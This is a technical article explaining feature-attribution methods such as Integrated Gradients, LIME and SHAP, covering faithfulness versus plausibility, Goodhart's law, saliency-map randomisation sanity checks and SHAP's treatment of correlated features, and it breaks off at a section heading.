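# Feature attribution and proxy failure: why an explanation that looks faithful can mislead

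## What attribution methods claim, and why the claim is hard to check

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A user supplies the model and one input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, and the technique returns a score for each part of the input. A positive score means the part raised the output, a negative score means it lowered the output, and a score near zero means it made little difference. With images, people usually colour each pixel by its score and call the result a heatmap or saliency map. These techniques exist because many of the models that predict best, including deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, do far more arithmetic than a person can follow.

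Such a list of scores is an attribution. Nobody can check it against the correct scores for a real model, even though it looks like a measurement. Researchers therefore judge attributions by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want to know.

A loan score makes the idea concrete. Suppose a lender computes

score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × history

with income in thousands of dollars a year, debt repayments as a percentage of income, and history as years of borrowing on record. An applicant with an income of 40, debt of 45 and a history of 3 scores 457. The average applicant (50, 30, 8) scores 542. To divide up the 85 missing points, multiply each weight by the applicant's distance from the average: income accounts for −20, debt for −45 and history for −20. The pieces add up exactly, and debt comes out as the main reason for the low score.

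The same applicant can also be compared with the people whom the lender recently approved, who average 65, 35 and 4 and so score 541. The gap is nearly the same, 84 points, but now income accounts for −50, debt for −30 and history for −4. The main reason has moved from debt to income, even though the formula and the applicant are the same, because the baseline changed. The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for a feature being absent.

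Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to f(x), relative to x′. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing it with a case where the cause is missing. What counts as missing is much less clear for a pixel than for a bankruptcy. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros that corresponds to no actual sentence.

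### Four methods

In the lender's formula each feature has one fixed weight. A neural network offers nothing so convenient, because the effect of a feature depends on its own value and on the values of all the others. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the slope of the output when feature i changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays put:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients as a local approximation to the weights of a linear model. One backward pass through the network computes them. Because the approximation is local, it can miss a feature's effect on the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns no credit to the only feature,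 even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets its full credit of 1. For any reasonably smooth model, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%.

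LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, requires no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. They then make many perturbations, changed copies of the input with some of the parts deleted or greyed out, and run the model on every copy. Finally they fit a simple linear formula g to the results, giving more weight to copies z that stay close to the original x. The attribution consists of the coefficients of the g that minimises

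Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short, for instance at ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that no linear formula will fit well if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x. Users can at least compute and report how well the formula fits the model on the perturbed copies.

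SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are known. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i. The factorials only count orderings. Imagine that the features arrive one at a time, in random order, and write down how far the output moves when feature i arrives; φᵢ is the average of that movement over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set v(S) to the model's expected output given the features in S. Since most models cannot run with blanks in the input, software has to fill the blanks with something, and a common shortcut treats the features as independent of one another.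 For a linear model that shortcut leads back to the sum in the loan example, weight times distance from the average.

### Why there is no single correct answer

Suppose two features are each either 0 or 1, the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The function AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1, while OR outputs 1 if at least one is. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so in each case there is one unit of change to explain.

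Under AND, the first feature added changes nothing, and the second moves the output from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Under OR, the first feature added moves the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, and a reader who sees only these scores cannot tell the two functions apart.

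Removing one feature at a time from the full input distinguishes AND from OR. Under AND, removing either feature drops the output to 0, so the scores are (1, 1). Under OR, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so the scores are (0, 0). But the scores sum to 2 under AND and 0 under OR, even though removing both features changes the output by 1 in each case.

| How to score a feature at (1, 1) | AND | OR | Question it answers |
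|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full input | 1 | 0 | Would the output change without it? |
| Add it, alone, to the baseline | 0 | 1 | Is it enough by itself? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does it add, averaged over all orders? |

Every row of this table is correct, but the scores measure different things. Suppose OR is a refusal rule, under which the lender turns down anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid default, and an applicant has both. Someone dividing responsibility for the refusal could reasonably give each a score of 0.5. The applicant probably wants to know whether clearing the default would have secured the loan. It would not, so the default scores 0 by that measure, and reading the 0.5 as "halfway to approval" would be a mistake. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes the same point in logical terms. The Shapley value measures how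 much a feature adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of other features, not whether the output needed that feature.

The other methods agree with either the removal scores or the Shapley values, sometimes depending on a setting. If AND is written as the product x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so that both have gradients, the gradient at (1, 1) reproduces the removal scores, while Integrated Gradients reproduces the Shapley values. LIME can approach either. When it is fitted to the four possible inputs with an intercept and Euclidean distance, its scores approach 0.5 for both functions as σ grows, and 1 for AND and 0 for OR as σ shrinks. At σ = 1, they are about 0.73 for AND and 0.27 for OR. Whoever runs the software therefore chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether the scores are closer to the removal scores or the Shapley values.

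Two attribution methods can disagree even on whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Lundberg and Lee use a toy sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1. But removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so measured by removal, each symptom contributes −3. Sundararajan and colleagues give a milder example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the first number, which sets the minimum, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", even though they were proposing Integrated Gradients.

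Real models have the same problem with many more features. Wang and colleagues point out that an input with d features has d unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many solutions fit. Researchers narrow the choice by adding requirements, such as that the scores must sum to the output, and different requirements lead to different methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, over six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The AND and OR examples suggest that some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions, rather than because any of them is defective.

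An attribution score can be wrong once someone has specified what it should measure. If a developer presents a number as the effect of removing a feature, and removing the feature has a different effect, the number is an error. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects. Most methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and these support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose that authors rarely state.

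### Faithfulness and plausibility

People mostly want an attribution to be true to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If we start with a system whose explanation is both faithful and convincing, then replace the system with one that works differently but keep the explanation, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

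Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an attribution makes sense can only measure its plausibility. People judge an attribution against their own idea of how to do the task. They cannot compare it with the model's reasoning, because they need the attribution to learn what that reasoning is. Collecting "correct" explanations from human annotators in advance does not help, since those record how a person thinks the model should work. Sundararajan and colleagues describe one such test, in which people draw a box around the object in a photograph and the evaluator measures how much of the attribution falls inside it. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf. A network may well use leaves to recognise butterflies, and the test would then penalise an accurate attribution.

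The newsgroup example of Ribeiro and colleagues also shows that an evaluation that rewards sensible-looking explanations can mark down a useful one. Their classifier sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Those words are an absurd way to tell Christians from atheists, but the explanation was useful because it revealed that the classifier relied on an accident of the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

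Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, took agreement with people as support for SHAP. They asked participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to divide the credit for the sickness score, and for the winnings of three men who were paid according to the best score among them. The answers matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT, a rival method. Because the participants knew the whole rule in each case, the result is decent evidence that Shapley's way of dividing credit agrees with common intuition. It does not show whether SHAP scores for a neural network reflect what the network does, and Jacovi and Goldberg name the paper among those that blur this distinction.

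An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so better decisions are a tempting but unreliable proxy for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, though the system is unfaithful by construction. A convincing explanation may be dangerous when people rely on it to understand the model's reasoning, as in their example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds.

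Tests without a human judge also rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find three in the literature: that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, that a model which makes similar predictions for similar inputs must reason similarly about them, and that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. The popular test of erasing the highest-scoring parts to see whether the output changes relies on the third assumption. AND and OR functions violate it, because each feature's effect depends on the other. Erasing parts of an input also damages it. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate problems caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how measures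 of faithfulness sometimes disagree about the same explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg call for measuring faithfulness by degree, meaning how far one can rely on a given method for a particular model, task or region of inputs. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for any method somebody will find an input on which it goes wrong. They think collecting such counter-examples has become unproductive. Measuring by degree seems right as a goal, but it makes the choice of measure matter more, because every available scale is a proxy for faithfulness.

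### Goodhart's law and other ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody leans on them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which applies the idea to AI benchmarks, credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For more precision one can turn to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it, and they distinguish four variants:

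- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors in it, as a coach does who picks basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds, like wind speeds beyond what the gauge can register.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises the grades and leaves the learning as it was.
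- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure, and its size is easy to work out in a simple case. If a method's test score is its true quality plus random error, both normally distributed around zero and equally variable, then a method that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. The best-scoring method is still the best choice in expectation, but its score overstates its quality on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem can be much worse when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal (here, true quality),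 meaning that huge errors are more common than huge successes. The proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated among the very highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, where optimising the proxy further does harm, and uses "benign" for the case where the goal has the heavier tail and further optimisation still helps. Which case applies to tests of explanations depends on how often poor explanations score well, and by how much their scores overstate their quality.

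A proxy can also fail without anyone optimising against it, whether by selection or by training. This happens when a reader takes a number that accurately answers one question as the answer to another. A judge may mistake a convincing explanation for the model's real grounds, and a loan applicant may mistake a Shapley value for advice on what to change. Stating clearly which question the method answers would prevent much of this confusion.

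A proxy such as how good a map looks can become less reliable when researchers use it to choose among methods. If a team tries several attribution methods and keeps the one with the best-looking maps, and other teams adopt it, the maps in use will look better whether or not they are more faithful. This can happen without anyone being dishonest or deciding to optimize for the proxy. Schuff and colleagues report that automatic scores for explanations become less meaningful the more often researchers use them.

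The pressure towards plausible explanations is even stronger when a system is trained directly to produce them. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, generates text to go with it. The training rewards resemblance to human explanations and nothing ties the text to the decision, so the text can be highly plausible with no guarantee of being faithful.

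Manheim and Garrabrant define Goodhart's law, in the strict sense, as optimisation causing the relationship between a proxy and a goal to collapse. Only selection and direct optimisation can produce it, because a misreading involves no optimisation. The relationship must also have existed in the first place. If a test never tracked faithfulness, years of choosing methods by it have not corrupted it, and the mistake was the original decision to use it.

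## Image saliency maps that survive the loss of the model's weights

Researchers often judged attribution methods for image classifiers by how the saliency maps looked. But a crisp outline of a bird might come from the photograph alone, even if it seemed to show that the classifier had found the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested which was true by destroying what the model had learned, drawing the map again and comparing it with the original.

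### Randomising the weights and the labels

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves a network of the same shape whose outputs are useless. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In the cascading test, they worked from the output towards the input, randomising one more layer or block at each step and redrawing the map, until no trained weights were left. In the layer-by-layer test, they randomised a single layer and kept all the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

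For photographs they used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a plain multi-layer network, each with both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained each network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps do not show how images relate to their labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same after the shuffling does not explain the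 link between scan and diagnosis.

They compared maps using four measures. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, computed on the signed scores and on their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches by brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients, which summarize the edge directions in each region. As a calibration, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

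### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed: its maps changed substantially when the weights did. So did the maps of Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

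map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues found that its pictures stayed the same however much of the network they randomised, on every network and dataset they tested. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output max(0, z). Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative gradients to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which produces clean, sharp pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

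In their most worrying example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays and drew the Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray before and after randomising all the weights. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor looking at the second could not tell that the network's weights were random. The label test gave a similar result. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit after the network was trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method seems to partially recover the input image.

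Grad-CAM is reported to pass, but the evidence is mixed. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Why the bird stays visible

After several blocks of the model had been randomised, people could still make out the bird in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input. SSIM, the edge-direction measure and the rank correlation of absolute values also showed that the maps resembled the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

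The cause is a multiplication. Gradient-times-input scores pixel i as

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by xᵢ. Randomising the weights changes the gradient and leaves xᵢ as it was. A black pixel scores zero under any network, while a bright pixel tends to get a large score of one sign or the other. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image by random numbers in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for sparse images such as digits.

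Suppose one pixel in five is white (1), the rest are black (0), and two networks have gradients that are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Their signed gradient-times-input maps have a correlation of about 0, but the absolute values of those maps have a correlation of about 0.58. A heatmap that shows only the strength of each score therefore discards the signs, the part that depends most on the model.

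In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) dropped the input multiplier from Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, and the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell by almost half. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplier. If it is dropped permanently, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

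They also found that the problem does not carry over to text. With BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as they randomised the first layer. Such a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the user adds up their scores to get one score for the word. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, and the numbers have no visible outline to preserve.

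### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. A picture of edges often looks like a sensible explanation because a person looking for a bird would look at its outline. Viewers who expect the classifier to have used the beak will find a beak among the highlighted edges and take it as confirmation.

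A toy network shows how edges can get into a map without any learning. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter w across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLUs are on. Inside a uniform patch of sky they are all in the same state, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This works just as well when w is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks.

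Even methods that pass the randomisation test can produce maps that show edges after the weights are randomised. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, as passing. SmoothGrad's map of the bird changes a great deal under randomisation, but it becomes a noisy picture of edges rather than the pure noise one might have expected.

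### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Two networks may also have similar maps because they actually respond to the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise this possibility about MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the picture. An untrained network could reasonably respond to the digit too, so the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks might both highlight it. ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one centred object, may have a milder version of this problem.

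In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester feeds to it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the comparison over several tasks t to which an image x could belong:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. The original test is the special case with only natural tasks.

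They then built tasks on which a trained network has to use different pixels from an untrained one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On a whole digit, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from only one. After training, the map highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's maps covered both.

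So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model, and Adebayo and colleagues overstated their case when they called some methods independent of model and data. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps that readers have to compare by eye, but they designed the tasks and so knew where the correct answer lay. Tests with a planted correct answer extend this approach. The problem with the bone X-ray remains, however. If a map looks the same for a trained and an untrained network on the images a doctor uses, the doctor cannot learn from it what the training contributed, however well the method does on pairs of photographs.

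The architecture matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections for each pairing of method and detector. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but 1 and 5 respectively on the older Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to alter, so the method behaves like the plain gradient there.

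### What randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two tests of Guided Backpropagation. The method does poorly under weight randomisation. But when they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, the network's output fell much further for patches picked by Guided Backpropagation than for those picked by the gradient, gradient-times-input or Integrated Gradients. They concede that blurring creates unnatural images and is also an imperfect standard. Still, one of the two rankings had to be misleading, and they found several reasons to suspect the randomisation test.

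Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. We can write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the part still in its trained state and g is the random part on top. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after g is randomised, so the two maps should resemble each other to some degree.

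Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation of the weights. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the random weights give the strong group a positive total effect on the next unit. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, the weak group then has only about a 3% chance of having a larger effect. The regions that stood out most in the map before randomisation will therefore usually still dominate it afterwards.

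Randomising a layer changes some networks very little. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer as well as through it. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Most of the explanation also stayed the same, as it should when the scores change so little.

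These arguments are most convincing for partial randomisation. They are weaker as a defence of a method whose map is unchanged after every weight has become random, as with the bone X-ray. Yona and Greenfeld's defence for digits might work better there, since an X-ray is also a bright object on a dark background.

### Scores that reward noise

SSIM has a separate defect. For two patches A and B, it multiplies a term for average brightness by

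(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A program that ignores the model and prints random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues note that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good results. They recommend using the test only to answer whether randomisation affects a map, and never to rank methods that pass.

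This matters because researchers had begun to promote methods for passing the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient-times-input that stops showing the bird when any layer of a VGG-19 network is random, while the plain version still shows it. The variant may well be an improvement, but once researchers design methods to pass the test, a better result is weaker evidence of a better explanation, because noise makes it easy to pass.

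The choice of measure can also make a method look worse than it is. Binder and colleagues mention a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues saw checkerboard patterns in the Guided Backpropagation maps of a randomised Faster R-CNN, and these raised the SSIM even as the highlighted area moved across the image. There is also no agreed cut-off for calling two maps similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99, so a method whose map still scores 0.95 would pass.

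Two similarity measures can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares a medical-imaging network's built-in explanation before and after the network's weights are fully randomised. The explanation looks like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which is 0.963, but a clear pass by the overlap between the top tenth of patches, which is 0.109 when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity stays high for any two smooth maps without negative scores, because both are close to a flat map.

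Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a check for whether the explanation becomes more complex after full randomisation. That should prevent random dots from passing the test, because they are as complex before randomisation as after it.

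### How researchers use the test in 2026

Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it. If a map hardly changes after randomisation has wrecked the model's predictions, nobody should use it as evidence of what that model learned from that kind of data. If only some of the weights were randomised, one should first check that the model's output really changed. The result applies only to the combination of method, model and task that was tested. Even random dots can pass, so a pass shows at most that the map depends on something randomisation changed, not that its scores are right.

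Recent papers mostly treat the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the published criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every convolutional and linear layer and compares the maps by rank order and edge directions, without SSIM. It still discards the signs, because it takes absolute values before ranking the pixels. On the fully random network, the LIME maps were constant because the output no longer depended on any patch of the image. The paper assigns such maps a similarity of 0 by convention. Other researchers have begun to run random-weight controls on features inside language models.

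The results still vary with the setting. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based weather model, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input both do well under full randomisation, unlike in the image experiments. *FedXCrop* (2026) tests explanations of a crop disease classifier. SmoothGrad's brightest point fell on the diseased spot more often, which would normally count in its favour, but a method can find the edges of leaf spots without help from the classifier. After randomisation of the final classifying layer, SmoothGrad's maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only with deeper randomisation. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that readers should interpret its success at finding lesions with that in mind.

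Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that includes the outcome of at least one randomisation test, on weights or on labels. They call these tests necessary but not sufficient. A separate item covers whether the scores are signed or absolute. Their summary of the evidence shows why authors should report the test outcome and the treatment of signs together. It lists Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input as passing both the weight and label tests, but cites Adebayo and colleagues, who reported a split result. Their example entry for an image classifier also records that Integrated Gradients passes under cascading randomisation, but omits the similarity measure and the treatment of signs, which can both affect whether that method passes.

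## SHAP and LIME on correlated inputs

LIME and SHAP compute their scores from a model's outputs, so they are less likely than Guided Backpropagation to produce the same explanation for a trained network and a random one. But most of those outputs are responses to perturbed inputs, many of which could never occur in real data. To explain a medical prediction, the software may combine one patient's waist measurement with another patient's weight. The model's output for this impossible patient then goes into the explanation. The explanation therefore uses the model's response to such inputs as a proxy for how it handles real ones.

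Mixing values from different people does little harm if the features vary independently, but if they are correlated, the scores can depend as much on how the software fills in missing values as on the model.

### How perturbed inputs become scores

LIME perturbs tabular data by adding random noise to each feature separately, then fits a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) took real records of criminal defendants and LIME-style perturbations of them, reduced all the features to two dimensions, and plotted the results together. The two sets of points still had clearly different distributions.

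Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, swaps values instead of adding noise:

1. Choose a set T of features and keep them at their actual values.
2. Fill in the other features with values from a background sample, such as other rows of the data.
3. Run the model on many inputs filled in this way, average the outputs, and subtract the model's average output over the data. Call the result g(T).
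4. Repeat for many sets T, then find the scores φ that best reproduce the values of g.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe the last step as a weighted least-squares fit. The scores minimise

Σ k(T) × (g(T) − Σ φⱼ)², where k(T) = (n − 1) / (C(n, |T|) × |T| × (n − |T|))

The inner sum runs over the features in T, n is the number of features, and C(n, |T|) is the number of sets the same size as T. The weight k is infinite for the full set, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. If the software evaluates every set, the fit gives exactly the Shapley values. Thirty features have about a billion sets, so in practice the software samples them.

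### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose a dataset has two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Model A outputs x₁ and Model B outputs x₂. The models give the same answer in every real case, so they can't be distinguished using real data alone. Janzing and colleagues use this dataset with Model A.

LIME distinguishes the models because its noise makes x₁ and x₂ unequal. Without a penalty on the formula, the scores are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. If LIME used only the real inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit either model perfectly.

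SHAP's scores at the input (1, 1) depend on how the software fills in a missing feature. Marginal sampling draws the value from the whole dataset, whatever the kept features are. Conditional sampling draws it only from cases that match the kept features. If we keep x₁ at 1, marginal sampling sets x₂ to 0 half of the time, so half of the runs use the input (1, 0), which never occurs. Conditional sampling always sets x₂ to 1. The average outputs are:

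| Features kept at 1 | Marginal, A | Marginal, B | Conditional, A | Conditional, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores for (x₁, x₂)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0, 0.5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

Under marginal sampling, adding x₁ raises Model A's average output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and adding x₂ changes nothing. Under conditional sampling, whichever feature comes first raises the average by 0.5, because knowing one feature reveals the other, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25, even though Model A never uses x₂.

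Sarpong and Commey say that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when the features are independent, and that the choice between them is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. This choice is easy to overlook, partly because SHAP itself mixes the two. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that Kernel SHAP defines its scores conditionally but estimates them by marginal sampling. Lundberg and Lee adopted this shortcut for convenience, and it therefore determines which feature gets the credit in the two-model example.

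### Being true to the model

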